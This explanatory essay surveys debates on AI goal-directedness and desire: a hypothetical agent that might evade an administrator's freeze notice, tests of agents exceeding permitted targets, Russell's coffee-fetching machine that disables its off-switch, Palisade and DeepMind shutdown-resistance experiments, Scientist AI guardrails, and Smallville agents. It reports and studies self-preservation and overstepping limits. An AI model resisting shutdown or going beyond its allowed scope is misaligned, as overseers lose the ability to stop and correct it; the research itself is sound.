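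The critic's argument seems stronger, at least while reviewers understand what they are approving. A system that optimises for the next hour's rating has much less reason to gather resources or prevent a shutdown next month. This protection weakens as the work gets harder to judge, because reviewers then approve steps that look sensible without being able to tell where they lead.

Soares's defenders also replied that Christiano had changed the question. Soares never denied that it is easy to plan something without wanting to do it. A novelist can plan a bank robbery without wanting to rob a bank, though she does want to finish her novel. Soares claimed that something has to keep a capable planner on course. For the town clerk's model, that might be only an aim of answering well, which falls far short of what the worry about shutdown requires.

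### The model and the system around it

A language model alone produces only text. To turn it into a language agent, developers add a prompt that states the task, tools such as a web browser, a file for notes, and a *scaffold*, the program that runs the model repeatedly and passes its commands to the tools. Several people in the discussion suggested that the wanting might belong to this whole system even if the model inside it has no lasting goal. They also expected commercial pressure to strengthen the wanting, because harder tasks need a system that deals with more obstacles by itself, so users will give it more freedom to act. This could happen without anyone training a network that has goals about the world.

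Suppose a library asks a language agent to move 40,000 catalogue records to a new database within a week. On Monday the export fails because half the dates use an old format, so the agent writes a converter. On Tuesday the server runs out of space, and the agent compresses the cover images. On Wednesday the new database rejects 300 duplicates, and the agent merges them. On Thursday an administrator posts a notice telling everyone to leave the new server alone until the following week.

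For Soares, this is a clear case of wanting in the behaviourist sense. The agent met three unrelated obstacles and returned to the same target each time. An observer who assumed that it wanted the records moved could have predicted on Monday morning that it would get past obstacles like these, even without knowing what they would be.

On Christiano's reading, the model has worked out several hundred times what should happen next, given the instruction and the log. Suppose somebody replaces the instruction partway through with "restore the old database". The next time the scaffold runs the model, the model will begin to undo its own work just as competently. The agent had stayed on course because the scaffold kept running the model with the same instruction.

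Both readings fit everything the agent did up to Wednesday, so the swap is a useful test. If the model itself had acquired the goal, it might finish moving the records before obeying, or put the old instruction back. If the goal was only in the prompt, the model should do neither. The model might also carry on because its log is full of steps towards the new database, in which case part of the goal would be in the system's notes.

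The administrator can't predict from the swap what will happen on Thursday. An agent whose target is "all records moved by Sunday" and an agent whose target is "all records moved, as far as the administrator allows" would have done the same things until the notice went up. Only the first has a reason to look for a way around the notice, wherever in the system its target is stored. But if the agent ignores the notice, the location affects the repair, because rewriting the prompt may be enough to fix a goal stored there, while a goal in the model's parameters would need retraining.

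### How much goal-directedness do markets and training favour?

Arguments about catastrophic AI often assume a *utility maximiser*, a system that always takes whichever action does most for its goal. Instrumental convergence gives such a system a reason to control everything. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that no physical system can do the calculations needed to maximise utility. Real systems that push towards goals are at best what she calls pseudo-agents. Her examples range from a thermostat, to a thermostat that also works the windows, to a system that funds research, influences the culture and builds a mining empire, all to keep one room at the right temperature.

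Grace thinks many useful systems could fall well short of that far end. Her example is a machine made of a huge number of if-then rules that reliably tidies a house. It makes a tidy house much more likely, but we shouldn't expect it to find strange new ways to get one, and nothing pushes it to become more single-minded.

People pay for goal-directed systems because they then don't have to decide on the steps themselves. But if a maximiser causes damage whenever its user states the goal slightly wrongly, customers have a reason to buy something weaker. Grace compares this with employers, who often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. She concedes that markets will probably still favour more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on people other than the customer. She didn't know what kind of system training most naturally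 produces, but guessed that systems in 2022 were closer to the rule-based tidier.

One of Grace's scenarios has dated. In it, customers mostly want programs that turn an input into an output, as an image generator does, but companies now sell agents that work unsupervised for hours. A fixed set of reflexes would also struggle with the library's week of surprises. Her scenario of an AI system that works to make Walmart profitable has held up better. The system plans and forecasts but doesn't try to manipulate everybody's brain, because that isn't the pattern of behaviour its developers built. Soares could say that this system wants Walmart to be profitable, but Grace denies that wanting in this sense implies taking *every* effective opportunity. Researchers would have to measure how strong the pressure towards maximising is and how much of it would lead to disaster.

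### The tasks that agents now complete

If Soares was right, AI systems should behave more as if they want things as they learn to do longer tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the usual measure of how long a task an AI system can do, the *50 percent time horizon*. This is the time a skilled person takes to do tasks that the AI system succeeds on half the time. The AI system is often several times faster than the person.

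Length in this sense is fairly close to what Soares had in mind. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page by METR, the non-profit that developed the measure, gives debugging a complex system as a typical task of several hours, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task. METR tests models together with a scaffold, so its results apply to the combined system.

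By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes in 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The second estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5 to 66 hours. METR then added longer tasks and published new results in November 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

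The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single model's horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that different assumptions about how long tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, while a systematic error in those human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, as timed for people, were almost equally hard for AI systems, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

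A language-model agent that works through a week's worth of debugging wants the bug fixed in the behaviourist sense, at least until the task ends. So people can no longer say, as they could in 2023, that language models show little sign of wanting because they fail at long tasks.

But METR's main tasks come with clear instructions, and a program can usually check the result. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, its staff judged none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models did the work of Epoch AI, a research group, to the standard it expects of its employees. Part of such work is deciding what to aim for. The long-task results therefore show agents pursuing targets that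 somebody else has stated clearly, but provide little evidence about whether agents keep targets of their own.

OpenAI built a more direct test after the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which agents persisted past their instructions. The test gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond the target it has permission to work on. *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without the safeguards used in OpenAI's products, and that GPT-6 Astra, the more capable model, never did.

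If skill at long tasks automatically made a system push past every obstacle, Astra should have done worse than Sol. Soares could reply that his argument requires only *some* target, and that Astra's might include staying within bounds. He could also reply that a system may behave well because it recognises a test. The result still counts against the simplest version of his worry, because it suggests that developers can change which obstacles a capable system tries to get past.

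### Scientist AI: predictions without a stake in them

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of modern AI, wants to avoid the problem by building a system that makes predictions but doesn't carry out tasks. He calls it Scientist AI, and in June 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) distinguish between predicting an action's consequences and choosing what to say because of its consequences. They think current training blurs the two. A model that learns to imitate people may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and rewarding a model for answers people like encourages it to influence people.

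A user gives Scientist AI some context and a statement that is either true or false, such as "It rains in Montreal on January 1st, 2030", and it outputs the probability that the statement is true, based on its training data. It can also return the intermediate statements it relied on, much as a person might support a guess about a theorem with a sketch of the proof.

Bengio and colleagues have two main ways of keeping goals out of the predictor. One is to rewrite the training text before the predictor learns from it. "Red is the best colour" becomes "Yoshua said that red is the best colour", which is true if he said it. The predictor must separately assign a probability to the claim itself. If a character in a novel begs for her life, an ordinary language model learns to continue the begging. Scientist AI should instead learn that somebody wrote those words, and look for the best explanation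 of why.

The other is *consequence-invariant* training, meaning nothing in training may depend on what happens after the predictor gives an answer. Even rewarding the predictor for accuracy in use would break this rule. A predictor of bank failures could improve its accuracy by announcing that a bank will fail and so starting a run on it. If developers kept whichever version had the best record after release, they might select for this behaviour. Bengio and colleagues therefore train on a fixed set of data and choose between versions using that data alone. They may add later events to the data for a future predictor, but only as further facts to explain.

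A separate guardrail decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor's own estimates of how likely a specified harm is if the system answers (p₁) and if it stays silent (p₀):

excess risk = log [p₁ ÷ (1 − p₁)] − log [p₀ ÷ (1 − p₀)]

An answer that would raise the probability of harm from 1 percent to 2 percent has an excess risk of about 0.70. One that would raise it only to 1.1 percent has an excess risk of about 0.10. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would withhold the first answer and release the second.

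Training might still produce a mesa-optimiser by accident, and its aims could lead it to underestimate harm. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely, because causing a serious disaster would take many wrong estimates that all fit together. They prove a bound:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Bengio and colleagues group all possible predictors by training error. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The proof assumes that C has a limit. They haven't measured either number but argue that both are small, in C's case because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers. They also accept that a network might hold beliefs it can't express in statements, which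 nobody could check by reading its explanations.

So far, Scientist AI is mostly a design. Bengio and colleagues specify what rewriting the training text must achieve but have no finished algorithm for doing it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, and the first use will be as a guardrail that blocks harmful actions by other companies' AI systems. Critics doubt that it will be ready soon enough to matter, because the leading companies are advancing quickly and spending heavily.

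### Turning a predictor into an agent

The most obvious objection to Scientist AI is that users will turn it into an agent. Somebody could write a short program that lists ten possible actions, uses the predictor to estimate how likely each one is to get the library's records moved, carries out the most promising one and then repeats the process. The predictor would have no desire to move the records, but the combined system would get past obstacles much as the library's language agent did.

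Bengio and colleagues say that their guarantees cover only goals that arise inside the predictor, not deliberate misuse or the safety of agents built on top of it. LawZero is itself working on such agents (*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026), and Bengio presents the predictor as a foundation for safe ones. Fortune (2026) quotes him as calling the pressure to automate work "irresistible". It also reports his worry that even a safe method could be misused, which is partly why LawZero has recruited a prominent board.

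An agent built this way would still have an advantage over one whose goals came from training. Christiano's objection to Soares was that people can control a goal they put in a prompt, but with an ordinary language model nobody can be sure the prompt contains the only goal. If Scientist AI works as intended, the goal will be in the program around the predictor, where an engineer can read and change it. The guardrail will be in that program too, so anyone who has a copy of the predictor and can write their own program can leave the guardrail out.

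## Simulated characters with written goals: do they have desires?

An engineer who builds an agent around a language model can keep its goal in a text file that anyone can read. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) did this for 25 characters in a simulated town called Smallville. They wanted the characters to be believable, like good characters in a video game. All 25 used the same language model, a version of ChatGPT that is now out of date. Philosophers still cite the town when they argue about whether AI systems have desires.

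### How a Smallville character works

Park and colleagues wrote a paragraph about each character's job, relationships and interests. The program split each paragraph into statements and stored them as the character's first memories. It then added descriptions, also in plain English, of what the character saw, did or heard.

The list soon grew too long for a prompt, so the program scored every memory and passed only the best to the model:

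score = recency + importance + relevance

A memory's recency score falls by half a percent for every hour of game time since the program last used that memory. The model rates the memory's importance from 1 to 10, and relevance measures how close the memory's meaning is to the current situation. The program rescales all three scores to between 0 and 1 and adds them. Suppose a character is talking to a customer. A memory of her party plans might score 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.9, or 2.3, while a memory of her breakfast scores 1.0 + 0.1 + 0.1, or 1.2. The party is more likely to affect what she says.

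The program also ran a step called *reflection* two or three times a day. It gave the model the character's 100 latest memories, asked what general questions those memories could answer, and stored the conclusions, such as that a student named Klaus is dedicated to his research. For *planning*, the model outlined the character's day in five to eight blocks, then broke these into steps of 5 to 15 minutes. Without a plan, the model would have Klaus eat lunch at noon, 12:30 and 1.

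### From a sentence to a party

Isabella works at Hobbs Cafe. Park and colleagues gave her the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. on February 14th, but didn't tell her whom to invite or how to prepare.

When Isabella met someone, the program retrieved her relevant memories, including those about the party, and prompted the model for her reaction. If the model wrote an invitation, the program stored the conversation in both characters' memories, so the guest could remember it and tell others. Isabella spent the afternoon of the 13th decorating the café with her friend Maria. Maria, whose description mentioned a crush on Klaus, invited him that night.

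Twelve characters heard about the party and five came. Park and colleagues interviewed the other seven. Three, including a painter who was busy with a show, had conflicting commitments. The other four said they were interested, but they hadn't planned to come on the day.

Park and colleagues said they were using ordinary verbs for these characters as shorthand and did not mean to imply "genuine agency". They compared the characters to animated Disney figures.

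### What the theories of desire imply

In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that systems like Isabella plausibly have desires, because most leading theories of desire imply that they do. Someone who wants tea usually tries to get some, enjoys the thought of it and keeps thinking about it. The theories disagree about which of these effects are essential to desire.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. In a common version, the person is disposed to do whatever they believe will bring it about. Isabella seems to have such a disposition, since she invited guests to her party and decorated the café. But a disposition also covers what she would do in other circumstances, and the evidence comes from a two-day run in which nobody obstructed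 the party.

On one view, a desire is an internal representation of the desired thing that causes action towards it. Isabella's representation is easy to find because it is a sentence in her memory. The philosopher Jerry Fodor also required that everyday generalisations about beliefs and desires be largely true of such representations. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think Isabella meets this condition too. Fodor held that people think in an inner language, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini remark that the inner language of these characters is English.

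Isabella also counts as having desires under Dennett's intentional stance and Donald Davidson's similar view, because treating her as wanting a party makes sense of many conversations that would otherwise seem unconnected.

David Lewis proposed that a desire is whatever internal state fills the role described by everyday truths about desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini think Isabella's stored goal fills this role, because her designers built the program to follow everyday psychology. Her goal does influence what she does and what she attends to. But everyday psychology also links desire to pleasure, and nothing in the program corresponds to pleasure, so whether the goal counts as a desire depends on how much of the role it must fill. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that she might not have desires under a theory based on the scientific study of human minds.

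**Learning from reward.** Schroeder's *Desire* (2006) describes a theory on which the central fact about desires is that they let us learn from reward. On his own version, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this learning, which in people depends on the brain's dopamine system. On this theory, Isabella probably doesn't desire her party, because the program stored memories of it but no reward signal strengthened whatever had made it a success. AlphaZero comes closer to having desires during training, when the results of its games change its network.

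On pleasure-based theories, to desire that something be true is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems true and displeasure when it doesn't, so Isabella has no desires if she feels nothing. The Brains Blog's *Pleasure and Desire* argues that pleasure can be unconscious, as when the gut sends the brain reward signals about sugar and fat. A pleasure-based theory might therefore not require consciousness, but Isabella has no obvious equivalent of these signals.

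### How much the agreement proves

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that anyone who denies that language agents have desires must add a condition to the leading theories, and that this condition needs independent support and must not have absurd consequences. They leave open which theory is right. Their argument covers language agents but not language models alone, whose dispositions they consider too fleeting. Some evidence supports this caution. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) reports that stated preferences matched behaviour only for certain models, and better in some conditions than others. In a second experiment, the models' answers were generally inconsistent when the researchers varied the test.

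The favourable verdicts are less independent than they look, because the theories draw heavily on everyday talk about beliefs and desires, and Isabella's designers used the same talk to build her program. If desire requires something that people always have and therefore never mention, several theories could leave it out. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini take this possibility seriously, so they claim a significant probability rather than a proof.

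In *Cognitive representation and AI wellbeing*, Bradley (2025) argues that both the behaviour and the architecture of language agents cast doubt on whether they have the relevant mental states. Smallville gives some grounds for doubt. A character named Tom knew that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at her party, but wasn't sure whether there was a party. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini write that Isabella invited every resident, but only half of the other 24 characters had heard about the party by the end.

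### Is the model only playing a part?

Each prompt gives the model a description of Isabella and a question about what she would do. A novelist could write a book this way, by giving her characters beliefs and desires and using these to work out what they do next. Most people would deny that the novelist's characters really want anything.

Park and colleagues also tested how believable their characters were by asking 100 people to rank interview answers. The full program's answers ranked above those from a version without memories and those from people paid to answer in character. This shows that the program portrays its characters well, but doing so doesn't require having their desires.

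Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply with what they call the Reality Requirement. A marionette has no desires, however lifelike it looks, because the puppeteer's beliefs and desires about each of its movements explain that movement. The novelist's characters fail the requirement for the same reason. Isabella meets it unless the language model has beliefs and desires about what she does. If it does, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say, at least one AI system still has desires.

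This reply saves their general conclusion but may give up Isabella's desire for a party. If the model wanted only to write a believable next line, it would drop the party as soon as the story called for that. The requirement that characters have no puppeteer also has an odd consequence. If a mindless program wrote a novel by keeping notes on its characters' goals, those characters would seem to meet the requirement, while the characters in an identical novel by a human author would not. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini could accept this, because such a program is not very different from Smallville.

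The model's own habits sometimes showed through. Other characters suggested that Isabella add a Shakespeare reading or a networking event to her party. These ideas didn't suit her interests, but she rarely refused, and later she said she was very interested in literature. Park and colleagues thought that training the model to follow instructions had made the characters too cooperative. An actor too polite for the part might produce the same effect. But people's interests also change with the company they keep, so the change in Isabella could have either explanation.

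### Is anything at stake for her?

The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he sees is off, although he sees nothing good about having it on. Radioman, as philosophers call him, pursues a goal, but it seems wrong to say that he has any reason to turn on radios. Sorbonne Université's *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?* explains how Butlin uses this case against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini. Butlin agrees that Smallville's characters are agents but doubts that their goals are desires, and he proposes two further conditions:

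- The system must choose its actions by practical reasoning, so that an action that doesn't serve the goal counts as a mistake. It is an open question whether language models have learned to do this or only to predict what people would write.
- The system must acquire and revise its desires in ways that tend to make them fit together. For instance, frustration may lead a person to give up one of two conflicting aims.

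Smallville's characters seem to fail the second condition. They reflect on their memories, but nothing in the program tends to make their goals more coherent. Isabella did acquire a new interest, but it came from agreeing with other characters and didn't fit her existing interests.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini give a partial answer by distinguishing being genuinely attracted to something from being merely disposed to get it, as an addict might be. They suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it reasons its way to that action from its basic goals. Isabella's decorating would meet this condition, but Radioman could also reason carefully about how to reach a radio without being attracted to the basic goal itself. *AI Welfare and the Problem of Genuine Desire* considers whether genuine desire requires conscious experience, which could exclude machines that have none.

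*Desire homuncularism* objects to how such systems are built, arguing that a system really cares about something only if it consists of parts that care. A company can replace an employee and still pursue profit, but a volunteer club's goals come from its members and change when new ones join. It is also easier to make goals like the company's seem achieved when they aren't. Someone might satisfy the company by altering a spreadsheet, and might likewise stop Isabella decorating by adding "the party was a success" to her memory. A human host would be harder to fool, because her friends and the empty café would contradict the false memory. This looks like a difference of degree, since engineers could give a language agent more ways to check. The argument also leaves open whether nonliving things could care, which some philosophers deny.

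### Does it matter that nothing is felt?

In *Is consciousness required for AI welfare?*, Veit replies to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini that AI welfare requires sentience, the capacity to feel. His objection is about whether things can go well or badly for Isabella, so somebody could accept it and still think she has desires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini connect desire to welfare through the theory that someone's life goes well to the extent that their desires are satisfied. If this theory is right and Isabella has desires, people could harm her by frustrating them.

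One thought experiment about the role of consciousness involves somebody who behaves exactly like an ordinary person but has no experiences. If this person gained a single permanent experience, of a plain white visual field, it is hard to see why getting what they want should suddenly become good for them. Adding a constant mild pleasure doesn't seem to help either. These cases count against the view that any kind of consciousness is enough to make getting what you want good for you. They count less against the view that the person must feel pleased or disappointed about the particular things they want.

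Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that people could know what intelligent aliens wanted before knowing whether the aliens felt anything. They also think an agent could act from duty without pleasure. By contrast, the philosopher Galen Strawson holds that a state can't be a desire for anything, or a belief about anything, without consciousness. If he is right, an unconscious Isabella has no desires or beliefs, even if her files list goals for her.

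### Whose desire would it be?

The 25 characters in Smallville shared one language model. Sam was running for mayor, and Tom disliked him and thought he was out of touch. If the characters' desires belonged to the model, it would want Sam both to win and to lose. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini instead ascribe the desires to the whole language agent and compare the model to a person's cerebral cortex. In a comment on the newsletter pauldfr, Goldstein similarly suggests that each chatbot conversation is its own agent, and that it is a mistake to look for one set of beliefs and desires for the whole model.

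A paper listed on Butlin's page at PhilPeople argues that the mind might instead be a running instance of the model, a persona within that instance, or a persona of the model itself. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) describes language agents as a predictive core attached to an engineered program, whereas brains developed prediction as a by-product of controlling a body. So it may be harder to find a single owner of a desire in a language agent than in an animal. The choice of candidate matters in practice because, as *Position* (2025) points out, governing an agent requires specifying what it is and is not.

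Isabella's traits probably don't all have the same source. The party would probably still have happened if another capable model had replaced ChatGPT and the files had stayed the same, but it would not have happened if someone had deleted every mention of it. Her excessive politeness, however, seems to have come from the model. This limits the safety argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, where Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say that language agents behave predictably because they store their goals in a form people can read. Someone who read Isabella's files could have predicted the party, but not that she would take up Shakespeare.

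### Does optimising imply desiring?

Even if Isabella desires her party, it doesn't follow that everything that optimises has desires. Natural selection can give mice thicker fur, but on almost any theory of desire, it doesn't desire that outcome. It has no beliefs or feelings, and it doesn't represent anything, so it can't learn by treating a represented outcome, such as warmer mice, as a reward.

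People can also desire something without optimising for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Janet, who craves a yellow mango but has none and isn't willing to go shopping. Defenders of the action-based theory can say that she is still disposed to get one, because she would if it were easier. This reply is less convincing for somebody who wishes pi were a rational number, since no action could make it one. Strawson imagines creatures that can feel but can't act, and thinks they would desire whatever would please them.

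Some theories close the gap between optimising and desiring, but each theory has a cost:

| To desire something is to... | Does every optimiser have desires? | Does every desire lead to optimising, if nothing prevents it? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be disposed to bring it about | Yes, if its effects count as actions | Yes | Someone who tends to stutter desires to stutter |
| Be disposed to do what one believes will bring it about | Only if it has suitable beliefs | Yes | Wishing that pi were rational is not a desire |
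| Behave in ways that make sense as wanting it | Only if that interpretation is a good one | Usually | Puppets qualify unless there is a further condition |
| Have a state that plays enough of desire's usual roles | No | Usually | It is unclear how many roles are enough |
| Use representations of it to drive learning from reward | No | No | Something that can't move or feel could desire sunny days |
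| Be disposed to take pleasure in it | No | No | An agent that acts from duty without pleasure has no desire to do so |

The first theory is close to wanting in the behaviourist sense, so Soares's argument about long tasks supports desires of that kind. But on that theory, desiring an outcome is just tending to bring it about. On the second theory, what a system does should also change with what it believes. Suppose someone falsely tells Isabella on the 13th that the café has burned down. If she desires a party in this sense, she should look for another room, but if she merely has a habit of inviting people to Hobbs Cafe, she would keep doing so.

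## Shutdown experiments: goal-seeking, or a misread instruction?

Nobody tried to stop Isabella's party, so Smallville gives little evidence of what an AI system does when somebody gets in its way. A person trying to switch the system off is a more important obstacle for alignment than most.

### The coffee argument

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that AI never had to evolve, so it never developed the survival instinct that leads animals to dominate others. They thought a machine would want to survive or dominate only if somebody built that drive into it.

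In the online discussion that followed, Stuart Russell, co-author of the textbook whose definition of an agent includes calculators, replied with a toy problem. A machine earns reward only by fetching coffee. A person might switch it off first, but the machine has a button that disables the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button, even though nobody gave the machine hatred or a survival instinct.

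Suppose the coffee is worth 1, the chance of being switched off is 20 percent, and pressing the button wastes time worth 0.05. Then the two plans are worth:

leave the button alone: 0.8 × 1 = 0.80

press the button: 1 − 0.05 = 0.95

Pressing is better whenever the chance of being switched off is above 5 percent. Zador objected that attacking people is risky, because they retaliate. In this example, retaliation would increase the downside of pressing, so the machine would press only if the risk of being switched off were higher. But it would still resist whenever the downside of resisting was small enough.

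LeCun said he understood the argument but thought it would matter only if designers were foolish. Later experiments tested claims close to two of his replies. The first was that once the coffee has arrived, the machine no longer has a reason to protect itself and people can turn it off. The second was that designers would put safeguards into the objective and correct it when problems appeared. Russell answered that Facebook had itself given a very powerful system the wrong objective, by maximising clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook had noticed and changed it. By then they mostly disagreed about whether people would state objectives well enough and fix them in time.

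### Palisade's tests

In 2025 researchers began testing language models for this kind of resistance. Palisade Research, a non-profit, writes in *Help keep AI under human control* that it expected that models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length would pursue goals relentlessly and get past obstacles even when people didn't want them to.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives an independent account of the main study, by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade. They gave thirteen models a list of maths problems, and a model had to run a command to get each new problem. Partway through, a message warned that the next request would trigger a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it went on to answer later problems anyway. They also varied what the prompt said about shutdown:

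| Instruction about shutdown | How often models resisted |
|---|---|
| No instruction to comply | 88 to 95% for o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 |
| Comply with shutdown requests | GPT-5 0%, o3 2%, Grok 4 72% |
| Comply even if this interferes with the task | Grok 4 67% |
| Shutdown takes priority over every other instruction | Grok 4 2% |

Thorstad finds the first row unsurprising, because the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that shutdown would do more than interrupt it. He also points out that nothing harmful depended on the outcome, that this was one study of one task, and that most of the resistance came from Grok 4. He thinks the results for the other twelve models could even be evidence against widespread resistance. That seems fair for models that had been told to comply. But without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4, and people who deploy agents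 won't always include it.

### What clearer instructions changed

Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda examined the same situation in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025). They rebuilt Palisade's test, ran it on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and read the model's reasoning. They ran each version about 1,000 times:

| Version of the test | Gemini 2.5 Pro complied at once |
|---|---|
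| Original, with no advance instruction | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, but also told that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer model | 100% |
| Asked to shut down only after handing in its answers | 100% |

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, with about 500 runs each. Given 1,000 runs without resistance, the true rate of resistance is probably below about 0.3 percent, though not necessarily zero.

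The 7 percent figure overstates how often Gemini resisted shutdown, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including an attempt to hand in answers early. Palisade counted only successful resistance. In every failure in the second version, Gemini's reasoning included the idea that it had to find a way to finish its task or at least avoid losing its work. Its reasoning also included uncertainty about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge in 33 percent of failures in the original version and 89 percent of the much smaller number in the second.

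A reader of the reanalysis objected that the second version's instructions weren't very ambiguous. The reader argued that if you were told to take a maths quiz and to let anyone who came for your pen have it, you wouldn't hide the pen. The researchers thought an escape room was a better comparison. If a player is about to pick up a key and a voice announces that taking it will end the game early, the player may well assume that the puzzle is to get round the announcement. It wouldn't have been absurd for Gemini to interpret the task this way, because the maths problems were very easy for it and the shutdown notice was dramatic.

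Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that the test gives little evidence of a drive to survive. They saw it as a warning about accidents in which unclear instructions lead to harm that neither the user nor the model was aiming for. They didn't claim that their wording would work everywhere.

### What the two groups still disagree about

Palisade's researchers accepted much of this. They said the models seemed to resist because of something like a drive to complete tasks, and that they had never attributed the resistance to a will to survive. But similar wording had not removed resistance in every model they tested. They also argued that somebody who searches long enough can find a prompt that eliminates almost any behaviour, so finding one doesn't explain the behaviour. Rajamanoharan and Nanda did find that Palisade's clarified prompts worked less well than their own in their version of the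 test.

In the discussion below the reanalysis, one critic raised a more basic objection, that the concern about shutdown had never depended on a machine loving survival. Russell's machine works out that being switched off would stop it from getting the coffee, and Gemini's reasoning about its unfinished task looked similar. On this view, a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning without removing it, and developers can't write an instruction for every troublesome means that a capable system might think of.

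One of the researchers replied that it matters a great deal whether a goal comes from the prompt or belongs to the model in every context. On this view, if people can set the goal in ordinary language, they can also set limits on it, and a rule that shutdown always comes first will hold. The critic answered that the danger doesn't require a lasting goal, because a system given any goal could work out afresh in each conversation that staying on is useful. The exchange resembles the earlier dispute between Soares and Christiano, and it bears on LeCun's confidence in safeguards. The experiment supports LeCun for one simple limit that the researchers knew they needed, but it is much weaker evidence about limits that nobody thought to state.

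### Was staying on a means or an end?

To say that a model resisted *in order to* finish its task is to make a claim about its reasons. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a way to test such claims. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if some alternative action would have been just as good for it, had that alternative been guaranteed to produce the same outcome:

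value of the action taken ≤ value of the alternative with the outcome guaranteed

In the coffee example, pressing the button is worth 0.95. Suppose somebody guarantees that the machine will stay on even if it leaves the button alone. Leaving it alone is now worth 1, so the machine had pressed the button in order to stay on. Suppose the button also beeps. Guaranteeing a beep without a press leaves the alternative at 0.80, which is still worse than pressing, so the beep was only a side effect. (The definition covers direct intent, and legal responsibility can extend to side effects that somebody foresaw.)

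Guaranteeing the coffee would also make pressing pointless, so by this definition the machine intends both to stay on and to get the coffee. Ward and colleagues count this as a strength, since people also intend the means to their ends. But a single test therefore won't show which is the means and which is the end.

Observers usually can't see what a system values, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural test, in which they guarantee an outcome and see whether the system acts differently. A user told GPT-4 that he might be having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call for help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin, provided he wasn't allergic. This suggests that its first answer was meant to get him to call for help.

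For the shutdown tests, two changes are especially useful. An experimenter could leave the shutdown script in place but assure the model that it will keep running whatever the script does. If the model then leaves the script alone, it had been interfering in order to stay on. The other change is to let the model finish its task before the shutdown. If it no longer interferes, it probably wanted to stay on only for the sake of the task. Together the answers give four patterns:

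| Interferes when staying on is assured? | Interferes when the task is finished? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | It was staying on to finish the task |
| No | Yes | It values staying on for its own sake, or for a goal beyond this task |
| Yes | No | It treats interfering as part of the task, for instance as a puzzle to solve |
| Yes | Yes | It has a habit of interfering, or didn't believe what it was told |

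Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran the second test, and all three models complied after submitting their answers. This is what LeCun said would happen once the coffee had arrived, and it counts against the two patterns in which a model keeps interfering after the task is over. They didn't run the first test, which would separate Russell's kind of reasoning from a misread instruction. If Gemini interfered so that it could finish the maths, assuring it that it would stay on should stop the interference. If it thought the notice was the real puzzle, it might interfere anyway. Its reasoning contains signs of both, so the result could differ from one run to the next.

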